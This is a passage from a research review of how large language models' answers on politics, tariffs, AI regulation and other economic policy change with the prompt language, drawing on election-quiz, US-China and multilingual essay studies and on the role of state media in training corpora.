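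Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave all 38 statements to seven open models in the original German and in an English translation by native German speakers. The models could answer yes, neutral or no. The researchers measured how closely each model's answers matched those of the parties in parliament and divided the seats of an imaginary parliament in proportion to the match. The model's left-right score was the average of the parties' positions, weighted by seats. A score of 100 percent would mean every seat went to the party furthest left.

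The average score was 13.5 percent left of centre in German and 15.0 percent in English. Individual models' scores changed by an average of 3.5 percentage points between languages, more than the 1.5-point gap between the two averages, because some models moved in opposite directions. Llama 2 7B moved the most, by 6.8 points. Scores varied more by model than by language, with the smallest models averaging 9 percent and the largest 22 percent.

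This score can change little between languages even when the answers change a lot. Llama 3 8B had nearly the same score in German and English, but it gave more than 20 neutral answers in German and none in English. On more than half of the statements, a German speaker would have got no clear view from the model, while an English speaker would have got a yes or a no. This difference matters to users, even though the model didn't reverse its position on those statements.

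Some of the extra neutrality may come from a difference in the instructions. In the prompts Exler and colleagues print, the English version tells the model never to explain itself, but the German version doesn't. Debevc and colleagues found that the phrasing of instructions was among the strongest influences on Political Compass scores.

Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025), in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, used the same 38 statements and asked each of them 100 times. They tested GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek's chat model in both languages, and measured how often each model's answer exactly matched a party's:

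| Party | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, German | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 58% | 66% | 37% | 61% |
| Greens | 58% | 84% | 39% | 63% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 55% | 76% | 42% | 71% |
| FDP (economically liberal) | 34% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 26% | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| AfD (far right) | 11% | 26% | 11% | 26% |

Both models were closer to every party in German than in English, including parties that disagree with each other. Neutral answers in English can explain this, since the parties seldom choose neutral and so rarely match a neutral answer. In English, GPT-3.5 matched the Greens on 58 percent of the statements and the AfD on 11 percent, so it matched neither on at least 31 percent. The models seem to have taken sides more often in German, but the order of the parties stayed much the same, with the AfD last in both languages.

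Findings differ on which language makes models more neutral. Most of the models Exler and colleagues tested gave more neutral answers in German, though DeepSeek R1 gave more neutral answers in English. In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) had also tested Llama models in both languages, using Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2024 European election. Kurtulus and Kruspe report that the German prompts in that study produced clearer positions than the English ones. The two studies used different prompts and statements, so the conflicting results may have little to do with German itself.

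Neither study of the 2025 election gives a separate left-right score for the economic statements. Kurtulus and Kruspe report that Grok, which they tested only in English, often changed its answers on tariffs, government debt, taxes and pensions between runs, even at a temperature of 0. A researcher who asked Grok about the top tax rate once in English and once in German could easily mistake this variation for an effect of language.

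### Why the shifts seem smaller here

These results cannot be converted into Political Compass points, and part of the contrast comes from how each test is scored. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" changes a Compass score but not a yes-or-no vote. The choice of test can make a large difference. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 moved almost five points to the right in French, but Weeber and colleagues found significant differences for it in at most two of their eight policy areas. Their use of 72 prompts per statement probably contributed to this gap, because averaging over many wordings reduces the influence of each one.

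Screening is another likely reason. Weeber and colleagues dropped nine of their 15 models for failing too many checks. Translating a statement also changes its wording, so the dropped models were probably the most likely to answer differently in another language. Barmettler excluded only Gemini, because of its refusals, and two of the remaining eight models were highly inconsistent. The reassuring result from the five-language study applies to models already found to be stable, and most users don't know whether theirs is one.

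Stronger models are not always more consistent across languages. GPT-5.4 and Claude fit that pattern, but the Llama and Mistral models in the Swiss study were also flagship products. The stable group in the five-language study included GPT-3.5 and a Phi model with only about three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). In Exler and colleagues' test, the large Llama 3 model had the same problem as the small one, giving more than 20 neutral answers in German and none in English.

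All the languages in these studies come from Western Europe, and Weeber and colleagues warn that Chinese or Arabic might give different results. Similarity between languages can't explain the contrast with the Political Compass, though, because results there shifted even among English, Spanish and French. A shortage of training text could explain why Mistral's outlier was Romansh, which has few speakers and little text, but not why Llama's was Italian.

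Naming the country in a proposal should narrow the gap between languages, because the answers then all concern the same country. None of these studies tested the same proposal with and without the country's name, so the size of that effect is unknown. Weeber and colleagues found that models answered country-specific statements differently from general ones, and translated statements differently from originals, but they don't report whether naming a country narrowed the gap between languages. Naming the country doesn't always close the gap. Every proposal in the Swiss study concerned Switzerland, and Mistral's answers to at least 15 of them were still no in German and yes in Romansh.

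## Tariffs, technology and the dollar in English and Mandarin

The four languages in Barmettler's referendum test are all spoken in Switzerland. US tariffs on Chinese goods, by contrast, are a dispute between two countries, and most people in each read about it in their own language. If the prompt language affects a model's position on any economic policy, US-China trade is a likely place to see it.

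In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on seven subjects on which the United States and China disagree. Three are economic: US tariffs, US limits on China's access to advanced computer chips, and China's search for alternatives to the dollar. The others are Taiwan, the South China Sea, Xinjiang and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad. The current version covers five American models, five Chinese models and one from Mistral. They include GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

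### A statement and its reverse

The tariff statement is that keeping US tariffs on imports from China "would do more to safeguard economic security than to disrupt global trade". The reversed form swaps the two effects. Models could strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree. Each model answered both forms of all seven statements 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, for 19,712 answers in total.

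The reversed form is there to catch acquiescence. The scoring has three steps:

1. Strong agreement scores +2, agreement +1, disagreement −1 and strong disagreement −2. A neutral answer or a refusal scores 0.
2. The researchers put each score on a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). Agreeing with the first tariff statement counts as pro-US, so its score stays as it is. Agreeing with the reversed form counts as pro-China, so its score changes sign.
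3. They combine the two signed scores:

net bias = (score on the statement + score on the reversed form) / 2

swing = |score on the statement − score on the reversed form| / 2

Suppose one model agrees with both forms. Its signed scores are +1 and −1, so its net bias is 0 and its swing is 1. A second model disagrees with the first form and agrees with the reversed one, so its signed scores are both −1, its net bias is −1 and its swing is 0. A researcher who asked only the reversed question would give both models −1 and call them equally pro-China.

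A model can also get a net bias of zero by giving a considered answer. If tariffs protect security exactly as much as they disrupt trade, both forms of the statement are false, and a model that disagrees with both gets zero.

The method made a large difference for Mistral Small, which agreed with most statements in both forms. Its average agreement was +1.22, but its net bias was only +0.05. The swing figures for whole models are less useful. Agreeing with the first form counts as pro-US on four subjects and pro-China on three, so most of Mistral's swing cancels out when the subjects are averaged, leaving 0.22. A model that scored +1.22 on every form would have a swing of 1.22 on each subject but only 0.17 overall. This problem does not affect net bias.

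### All 11 models moved the same way

Every model's average position across the seven subjects was closer to the pro-China end of the scale in Mandarin than in English. The shift averaged 0.837 points, about a fifth of the scale, and ranged from 0.49 to 1.32 points across models.

Guey and colleagues repeated the test in Portuguese to see whether any language other than English would produce the same shift. The models moved towards the pro-China end by only 0.12 points on average, and three of the 11 did not move that way. Most of the Mandarin shift is therefore specific to Mandarin or to how these statements read in it. Guey and colleagues suspect that the cause is state media's influence on Chinese training text, but they did not test this.

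The average over seven subjects is a poor guide to the models' positions on tariffs, but the study's supplement gives scores for each subject. Negative scores are pro-China. The three figures marked ≈ are calculated from the models' overall averages.

| Model | Tariffs, English | Tariffs, Mandarin | Chips, English | Chips, Mandarin | Dollar, English | Dollar, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
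| GPT-5.3 | −0.95 | −1.54 | 0.92 | 0.16 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.56 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ≈0.7 | −1.12 | 1.00 | 1.36 | −0.97 | −1.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | ≈−0.1 | ≈−0.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.27 | −1.51 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.64 | −1.30 | 0.97 | 1.76 | −1.00 | −1.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.15 | −1.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | −1.47 | −1.85 |
| ByteDance Seed 2.0 Lite | −0.51 | −1.84 | −0.09 | −1.60 | −0.05 | −1.25 |
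| Qwen3.6 Plus | −0.38 | −1.24 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −1.00 | −1.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | −0.62 | −1.23 | 0.45 | −0.47 | −0.83 | −1.80 |
| GLM 5.1 | −0.04 | −0.46 | 0.38 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −1.34 |
| Mistral Small | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.03 | −0.57 | −0.05 |

On tariffs, the models' average answer moved from almost exactly zero in English, which favors neither side, to about −1 in Mandarin, which means agreeing that the tariffs disrupt trade more than they protect security. Language mattered more here than the country where the model was made, since American and Chinese models were only 0.38 points apart, less than half the shift between languages.

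Claude, Grok and DeepSeek tended to answer in English that the tariffs do more good for security than harm to trade, but tended to answer the opposite in Mandarin. GPT-5.3 criticized the tariffs in both languages, more strongly in Mandarin.

GPT-4o mini also moved towards the pro-China end, but it had no overall position in Mandarin. Its score there was zero even though it never refused or gave a neutral answer, so its answers to the two forms must have cancelled out. The same is true of Mistral, which had hardly any position on tariffs in English either.

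The results for chips were much less uniform. The average shift was only about 0.3 points, and GPT-4o mini, Claude and Grok moved clearly towards the pro-US end in Mandarin. ByteDance's Seed moved furthest the other way, but nearly half of its answers on chips were neutral. Its English score was close to zero, so it seems mostly to have gone from taking no side in English to taking one in Mandarin.

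On China's alternatives to the dollar, the average shift was about 0.6 points, partly because some models expressed the same view more strongly in Mandarin. GPT-5.3, Claude, Grok and Qwen all scored about −1 in English, the score a model gets if it always chooses the milder pro-China option. In Mandarin they scored from −1.5 to −1.96, so they chose "strongly" far more often.

### What the tariff score measures

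On this scale, saying that US tariffs disrupt trade more than they protect security counts as pro-China. An economist who says so gets the same score as a spokesperson for the Chinese government, even though the economist may be thinking of higher prices for American importers or retaliation against American farmers, and may say the same about US tariffs on Canadian steel. Someone who wants the US to be tougher on China but thinks tariffs are a poor way to do it would also be labeled pro-China.

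Judging by the models' scores, the label seems to fit tariffs badly. In English, GPT-5.3 scored −0.95 on tariffs but +0.62 on Taiwan and +0.97 on Xinjiang. The American models as a group, averaged over both languages, scored −0.39 on tariffs and −1.02 on the dollar but +0.82 on Taiwan. That pattern would not follow from a general sympathy for China, but it would follow from a fairly ordinary view of trade and currencies combined with support for US policy on security and human rights.

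However, the economist's reasons apply equally in both languages, so they can explain why a model is critical of tariffs but not why it is more critical in Mandarin. The shift could mean that models favour free trade more in Mandarin, or that they are closer to the Chinese government's line, which also opposes US tariffs. A question about Chinese tariffs on American goods would distinguish between these explanations. A model that favours free trade more in Mandarin should also oppose those tariffs more in Mandarin, while one that follows the Chinese government should defend them. The study has no such question, so the tariff result is good evidence of a shift against US tariffs but not of a shift towards China.

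Neither explanation fits Claude and Grok well. In Mandarin, both models' answers were almost two points less favorable to the tariffs than in English, but more favorable to US limits on chips and to a US commitment to defend Taiwan.

The Mandarin statement may also differ slightly in meaning. It compares the benefit (效) of protecting economic security with the harm (弊) of disrupting trade, whereas the English compares only how much the tariffs do each. Responding to the Mandarin is therefore closer to judging whether tariffs are worthwhile. Both Mandarin forms contain these words, so reversing the statement cannot cancel their effect. The wording is unlikely to explain the whole shift, since the statement about chips has the same construction and its scores moved far less.

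The tariff result is less solid than it may look from the number of answers, because it rests on one statement and its reverse in each language. Guey and colleagues varied the introduction and instructions around each statement, but the 64 repetitions all used the same statement. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that paraphrasing the Political Compass could create a shift or remove one, and nobody has checked whether the tariff shift would persist if the statement were paraphrased.

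### Other disputes between countries

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, reporting only marginal differences between languages. They asked four models about 109 historical events on which two of four powers (the US, the UK, China and the Soviet Union) disagreed. Each prompt contained a neutral description of the event and each country's view. The model could choose either view, call both equally correct or reject both. The researchers machine-translated the English prompts into Chinese, Russian and French.

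On the 14 events involving the US and China, the four models together chose the American view about as often in English (52 percent) as in Chinese (50 percent), but individual models shifted more. GPT-4o mini dropped from 79 percent in English to 57 percent in Chinese and the Russian model GigaChat-Max from 71 to 50, while Qwen2.5 rose from 29 to 50 and Llama 4 Maverick from 29 to 43. These are net changes of two or three events each, so chance could account for some of them.

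French made a bigger difference. Qwen2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick each called the two views equally correct for 6 of 14 events in English (43 percent) and 13 of 14 in French (93 percent).

The collection has 16 events about sanctions and trade conflicts, including the US–China trade war that began in 2018. Salnikov and colleagues group their results by country pair, not by subject, so the marginal differences they report can't be read as a finding about trade. Their prompts also include both countries' arguments, while the tariff statement does not. A model given both arguments may rely less on what it learned in each language, though neither study tested this.

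*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, January 2026) reported that models reversed their stance between languages in 36.7 percent of cases. The study put 24 political issues to nine models, but this figure covers only the seven issues that involve countries with different languages and the seven models that could answer the translated questions. That would be 18 of the 49 combinations of model and issue. For example, GPT-4o mini supported Greece's claim in the Aegean Islands dispute when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

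Some of these reversals may come from unstable answers. The researchers asked each question in three wordings, at a fairly high temperature of 0.9, and took the majority answer. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models gave conflicting answers to the three wordings even in English. A model that inconsistent could easily support India in one language and Pakistan in another by chance.

None of the seven issues is about trade. Among all 24, the closest to an economic measure is four Arab countries' 2017 blockade of Qatar. Every model's majority answer was that the blockade was unjustified, however the question was asked, although Mistral and GPT-4o mini each gave the opposite answer to at least one wording. But all the countries in that dispute speak Arabic, so comparing languages could not show whether a model favours the side whose language it is using.

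Studies of China also disagree about whether prompting in Chinese moves a model's answers closer to the Chinese state's positions. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. It found that 16 percent of answers to Chinese prompts presented matters in line with the Chinese state, compared with 6 percent for English prompts, and the share was higher in Chinese for every model. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) found differences between the two languages in 15 of 17 models on the question of Taiwan's sovereignty, but some went the other way. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers by Taiwan's standards and gave DeepSeek Chat five points out of ten in Chinese but only one in English. Qwen and Kimi, two other Chinese models, also scored lower in English.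 The shift that Guey and colleagues found in all 11 of their models therefore does not hold for every model and every set of questions.

### Protectionism in longer texts

Few other researchers have compared models' positions on trade or industrial policy across languages, and those who have did so within broader studies. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. In Arabic, the models were relatively favourable to advocates of free markets. This is indirect evidence at best, because a model can describe a politician favourably for reasons unrelated to trade.

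Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, used prompts closer to ordinary use. They asked GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 for letters, report outlines and other texts on 60 issues from American and Chinese news. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Another model rated each text on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable.

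Two trade issues, American protectionist policies and the effect of China's electric car boom on the US, were among the five US-related issues on which Llama 3.3's English and Chinese texts differed most. China's push for self-reliance in technology, a matter of industrial policy, was among the five China-related issues on which the texts differed most for both Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini. On that issue, changing the language altered the texts more than switching between American and Chinese models did. The ranking measures the size of the differences, not their direction, so it cannot confirm that Mandarin makes models more critical of tariffs.

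The lack of reversed statements also makes a change of position harder to tell from a change of tone. The share of GPT-4o mini's texts that were entirely favourable rose from 6 percent in English to 22 percent in Chinese on issues concerning China, and from 10 to 19 percent on issues concerning the US. Some of its apparent support for China may therefore come from a tendency to write more positively in Chinese. That tendency can't explain the results for the Chinese models, whose texts on US issues were mostly or entirely unfavourable about 19 percent of the time in English and 30 percent in Chinese.

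## Regulation and automation in longer written answers

Questionnaires force a model to choose between fixed answers, but users are more likely to ask for an essay on AI regulation or a summary of the arguments about a tax. A model may take a clear side when forced to choose but write a balanced essay on the same subject, or pick the neutral option but write mostly about one side. Changing the language may therefore shift a model's questionnaire answers but not its longer answers, or the reverse.

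### Why a forced choice may not predict an essay

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models in English about ten contested topics, using both five-point multiple-choice questions and requests for free text. Three of the ten models then rated the texts on the same five-point scale. For the seven open models, the multiple-choice and free-text scores had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match, and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of cases.

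Wording also affected the two formats differently. When the researchers replaced one side's vocabulary with the other's, such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", the open models changed sides in 24 percent of the multiple-choice pairs but only about 10 percent of the written ones (8 to 20 percent, depending on which model rated the texts). Since translation always changes the vocabulary, this may be one reason forced-choice tests find language shifts. Slanted assumptions in the question usually influenced the written answers more than the multiple-choice ones. None of the ten topics was trade, taxes or business regulation, so the figures may differ for economic policy.

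Questionnaires may also make it too obvious what they are measuring. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked general values, such as power and hedonism, for each of eight open models. Two standard questionnaires gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. A third ranking, based on how likely each model was to produce various prewritten replies to real users' questions, had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the questionnaires. When the researchers reworded the questionnaires to hide what each item was about, the models' answers became less consistent.

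A more direct approach is to measure the texts themselves. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 templates drawn from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, including AI regulation. They tested models only in English. When the requests favoured neither side, at least half of GPT-4o mini's texts took the same stance, which could be neutral, on 180 of the issues. Lim and Röttger used 100 of these templates to compare English and Chinese.

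*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found that templated requests can exaggerate a model's lean compared with more natural ones, especially when the user is supposed to be neutral. Templates also cover only part of what people ask. Of 324 real prompts about AI that Chalkidis collected from public chat logs, 64 asked for help with writing, while 175 shared an opinion or asked for the model's. Both studies that compare longer texts on economic issues across languages use templated writing requests.

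### How to find a model's neutral point

*Clash of Languages* covers the most languages. It tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large, in 16 languages on 14 topics, and collected about 74,000 passages. AI regulation is the topic closest to economic policy. Others, such as healthcare and renewable energy, have an economic side, but none is about taxes, trade or automation.

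The researchers wanted to know whether a model's neutral writing leans towards one side, and whether the lean depends on the language. For each combination of model, language and topic, they followed these steps:

1. The model writes ten passages for a policy, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The requests are for news articles, editorials, analyses, reports and summaries.
2. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar passages get similar numbers.
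3. A simple classifier learns from the 20 one-sided passages how to estimate the probability, p, that a passage argues for the policy.
4. The classifier gives each neutral passage a score:

score = 2p − 1

5. The researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 with two other conversion programs, put the three sets of scores on a common scale and average them. The average over the ten neutral passages is the neutral point.

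If the classifier gives a neutral passage an 80 percent chance of arguing for the policy, the passage scores +0.6. If it gives a 50 percent chance, the passage scores 0. The common scale in step 5 uses standard deviations, so the final figures can fall outside the range from −1 to +1.

Suppose a model's German passages in favour of AI regulation are mostly about privacy, and those against it are mostly about costs to business. A "neutral" German report that is mostly about privacy will then probably count as in favour, even if it recommends nothing.

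The method is more reliable for averages than for single texts. In 95 percent of the combinations, the passages in favour scored higher on average than those against. The researchers also asked three people to rate neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing the scores. For individual passages, the correlation between a person's ratings and the classifier's scores was 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two people rating the same English passages. For averages by topic, the correlation with the classifier rose to 0.51 to 0.77.

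### How much of the variation comes from language

The main result of *Clash of Languages* is that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model. This is true only of a small part of the variation:

| Source of variation in the neutral passages | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences within one model, language and topic | 88.0% | n/a |
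| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |

Language accounts for 62 percent of the systematic variation, which is what remains after averaging out the differences between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. It accounts for only about 7 percent of the total variation. Comparing one essay on AI regulation in Japanese with one in Thai therefore gives very little information about the effect of language.

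The researchers attribute the 88 percent of variation within each group mainly to the wording of the prompts. The ten neutral passages in each group came from ten different prompts, which varied in the type of text, the subtopic and the phrase that asked for neutrality. For five models, the researchers generated the neutral passages again at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from the answers. The share of variation within each group fell only from 87.3 to 86.8 percent. Some of this variation may still come from errors by the classifier, which was trained on only 20 passages.

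Most of the effect of language depends on the topic. Language alone accounts for 1 percent of all variation and its combination with topic for 6.4 percent, so answers in one language can lean towards one side on healthcare and the other on crime. The pattern was similar across models. Each model's results were compared with the average of the other ten, and the mean correlation was 0.61.

They also compared the typical effects of three changes on the neutral point:

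| Change | Typical movement |
|---|---|
| A different language | 0.284 |
| A synonym for the neutral phrase, such as "regarding" for "about" | 0.163 |
| A different model | 0.085 |

The comparison suggests that one word choice cannot explain the whole effect of language. But replacing a single phrase with a synonym had more than half the effect of changing the language, and a new translation would change several phrases at once.

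The choice of prompts is another possible cause. The researchers drew ten of the 125 neutral prompts on each topic at random, separately for each language. By chance, more of the Japanese prompts on AI regulation might have been about privacy, and more of the Thai ones about innovation. Adjusting for the subtopic hardly changed the results, but the researchers could not adjust for every difference in wording.

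Their own figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. They estimate that up to 45 percent of the variation within each group, or about 40 percent of all variation, comes from prompts that push all the models in the same direction. Averaging over ten prompts would reduce this to about 4 percent, which the analysis would then count as an effect of language and topic. In the worst case, more than half of the 6.4 percent could therefore come from chance differences in the prompts used for each language. This could also make the models look more alike, because they all received the same prompts.

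### AI regulation in 16 languages

These are the neutral points for AI regulation, averaged over the 11 models. Positive figures are closer to the case for regulation:

| Language | Neutral point | Language | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | +0.49 | Indonesian | 0.00 |
| Russian | +0.38 | Arabic | −0.11 |
| Spanish | +0.31 | French | −0.15 |
| German | +0.23 | Vietnamese | −0.21 |
| Portuguese | +0.17 | Swahili | −0.22 |
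| Chinese | +0.14 | Greek | −0.29 |
| Turkish | +0.10 | Hindi | −0.40 |
| English | +0.01 | Thai | −0.44 |

Zero is the average of the 16 languages, so English is typical of the group but not necessarily balanced. Japanese and Thai, the two most extreme languages, are 0.93 apart, more than five times the typical effect of a synonym. A large gap is likely, though, when comparing the extremes of 16 languages. On this topic, the languages are about three times as spread out as the models.

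The order of the languages has no obvious explanation. German and French fall on opposite sides of the average, as do Spanish and Greek. The researchers compared the neutral points with answers to related questions in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and found no significant link on AI regulation or any of the other ten topics they could match. With only 16 languages, the test could easily have missed a real link.

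These scores do not show that models favour stricter AI rules in Japanese than in Thai, because each scale is built from passages in one language and its two ends may mean different things in another. For example, if a model's Japanese passages against regulation call for no AI laws at all, while its Thai ones only ask for lighter rules, the Japanese scale has a more extreme anti-regulation end. A moderate report would then score closer to the pro-regulation end in Japanese than a perfect translation of it would in Thai.

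Ambiguous wording in the prompts adds to the uncertainty. One of the five sentence patterns asks for an article for or against "algorithmic governance", which can mean rules for algorithms or government by algorithms, so a translator may have to choose one meaning. Another pattern inserts the supposedly neutral word "concerning", and the English prompt then asks for an analysis of "concerning arguments about AI regulation", which sounds like a request for worrying arguments. A translation may lose that meaning. Each problem affects only some of the prompts, but either could shift the results in one language and not in another.

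Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases once into each language. Another model later gave 89 percent of the translations the highest mark for accuracy, but two separate checks both flagged 124 of the 1,770 phrases. Most of these were the words that tell the model which side to take, such as "supporting" or "questioning". The researchers had not finished reviewing the flagged phrases by hand. They present their result as the combined effect of language and these particular phrases because they did not test a second translation. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did test one for the Political Compass.

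### Help with arguments for each side

A model whose supposedly neutral reports lean to one side can still be even-handed, meaning that it helps supporters and opponents of a policy equally. For *Clash of Languages*, Gemini 3 Flash judged the even-handedness of 12,318 pairs of passages, each with one passage for a policy and one against it. It rated 85.5 percent of the pairs even-handed. In 13.4 percent, the model that wrote the passages had given more help to the side in favour, and in 1.2 percent to the side against.

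| Model | Even-handed pairs | Variation explained by language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.6% | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large | 98.8% | 7.2% |
| Mistral Small | 97.1% | 8.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.9% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 84.8% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.2% | 6.7% |
| Solar Pro 3 | 79.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen Plus | 78.2% | 9.7% |
| Command A | 78.0% | 11.4% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 69.2% | 10.2% |

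The last column gives the share of variation in each model's neutral passages that language explains, alone or combined with topic. Models with a lower share tended to be more even-handed, but 11 models are too few to be confident in the link. One exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had one of the lowest shares but was less even-handed than most.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. On a smaller set of pairs, Gemini rated 85.9 percent even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2 percent. The researchers read 12 of the pairs on which the two judges disagreed and agreed with Gemini's rating on 11. In some of those 11, the model had listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one. Some of the passages Gemini judged were its own, but the other judges rated those about equally well.

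Answers were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change. On each of the other 11 topics, including AI regulation, more than 82 percent of the pairs were even-handed. The study does not break down even-handedness on AI regulation by language, so it cannot show whether an opponent of AI rules gets better help in English than in Japanese.

In all 16 languages, passages against a policy contained more hedging (caveats and counterarguments) than passages in favour, by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The gap was about 1.6 times that average in English and German, and among the smallest in Swahili and Japanese. These figures combine all 14 topics, so the gap on AI regulation could be different.

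### Economic issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger used one model to rate all their texts, English and Chinese, on the same scale, which avoids the problem of a separate scale for each language. Their 60 issues include several on economic policy and one on how the US government dealt with Boeing's safety failures, which is the closest any of these studies comes to ordinary business regulation.

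For each issue, they compared the mix of ratings in the two languages using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is usually scaled from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (nothing in common). If texts could only be favourable or unfavourable, a change from 58 to 70 percent favourable would give a divergence of about 0.011, and a change from 24 to 76 percent would give about 0.2.

| Issue | English and Chinese prompts | American and Chinese models |
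|---|---|---|
| US economic policy | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| US approach to inflation | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| US–China trade | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Effect of China's electric car boom on the US | 0.024 | 0.075 |
| US–China economic cooperation | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| US protectionist policies | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| US chip export controls on China | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| US response to Boeing's safety failures | 0.042 | 0.089 |
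| China's 2024 economic stimulus | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| China's push for self-reliance in technology | 0.211 | 0.010 |
| Average of all 60 issues | 0.066 | 0.056 |

On nine of these ten issues, language made less difference than it did on the average issue. The figures for US economic policy, inflation and US–China trade are so low that they may be due to chance alone, since each model wrote about 100 texts per issue in each language. Someone who asks one of these models for a report on US economic policy can expect much the same stance in English and Chinese.

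The trade result seems to conflict with the large shift on tariffs that Guey and colleagues found in Mandarin. However, a report on trade can describe imports, exports and disputes without judging whether tariffs are worthwhile, while the tariff question required a judgment. The texts on protectionism are closer to the tariff question, and they did vary more by language. The studies also used mostly different models, so the contrast could come from the models as well as the format.

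Language mattered most for China's push for self-reliance in technology. This is an industrial policy but also a prominent national goal. The divergence was much closer to that for Xi Jinping's approach to governance (0.224) than to those for the other economic issues, so the shift may reflect how the models write about China more than their position on industrial policy.

For Boeing, the choice between an American and a Chinese model made about twice as much difference as the language. Language mattered more for GPT-4o mini, and Boeing was one of the five US-related issues with the largest differences for that model. Because the issue combines safety regulation with the reputation of an American company, it is weak evidence about how models would write on rules for banks, landlords or employers.

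### Automation

No published study seems to have tested whether models' answers about automation, including job losses, a robot tax and a basic income, change with the language. Chalkidis included the adoption of AI as a topic, and Röttger and colleagues included its effect on society, but neither study compared languages. The results on AI regulation cannot fill this gap, because a person can support strict safety rules for AI and oppose a robot tax, and a model's answers could differ in the same way.

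## What the text in each language teaches a model

A model learns most of its arguments about tariffs or taxes from its pretraining corpus, and mostly different people publish on economics in Mandarin, Spanish and German. Differences in the text are therefore an obvious possible cause of shifts in a model's positions between languages.

Much of what people publish never reaches a model, though. Suppose in one language a trade union, an employers' federation and three newspapers publish articles about the minimum wage. The newspapers charge their readers, so the program that collects web pages for training gets only their headlines. The federation publishes ten times as many articles as the union. A filter then discards short or badly written pages, including most readers' comments. When someone asks about the minimum wage in that language, the model may repeat the federation's arguments,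 even if most speakers of the language disagree with them.

Many training datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive that held more than 250 billion web pages by February 2024. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that state-owned news outlets often leave their articles free to read, while independent newspapers have lost income. They add that some newspapers, such as the New York Times, are suing to keep their articles out of training data. They argue that any institution large enough to fill the web with free text, including companies and interest groups, could gain influence over models. In economic policy, these institutions might include central banks, business associations and think tanks.

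Filters don't reliably remove text published to persuade. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl contains material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. A filter that selects well-written pages can't detect who paid for them, and it may even favour such material. *The Digital Poisoners*, a post on Brandizzi's personal blog, reports a count of Russian propaganda in Nemotron, a training dataset from the chip company Nvidia. The high-quality part had about 30 such documents per million and the low-quality part had 2 per million. One blogger's count is weak evidence, and both rates are tiny.

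### State media in a Chinese corpus

In six studies published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight and colleagues traced state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, from a training corpus to chatbots' answers. They measured how favourable the answers were to governments, leaders and political institutions. None of the studies measured positions on economic policy.

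The researchers began with two collections of Chinese text. One contained about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the ideas of Xi Jinping. They compared both collections with the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset of cleaned and deduplicated text from Common Crawl.

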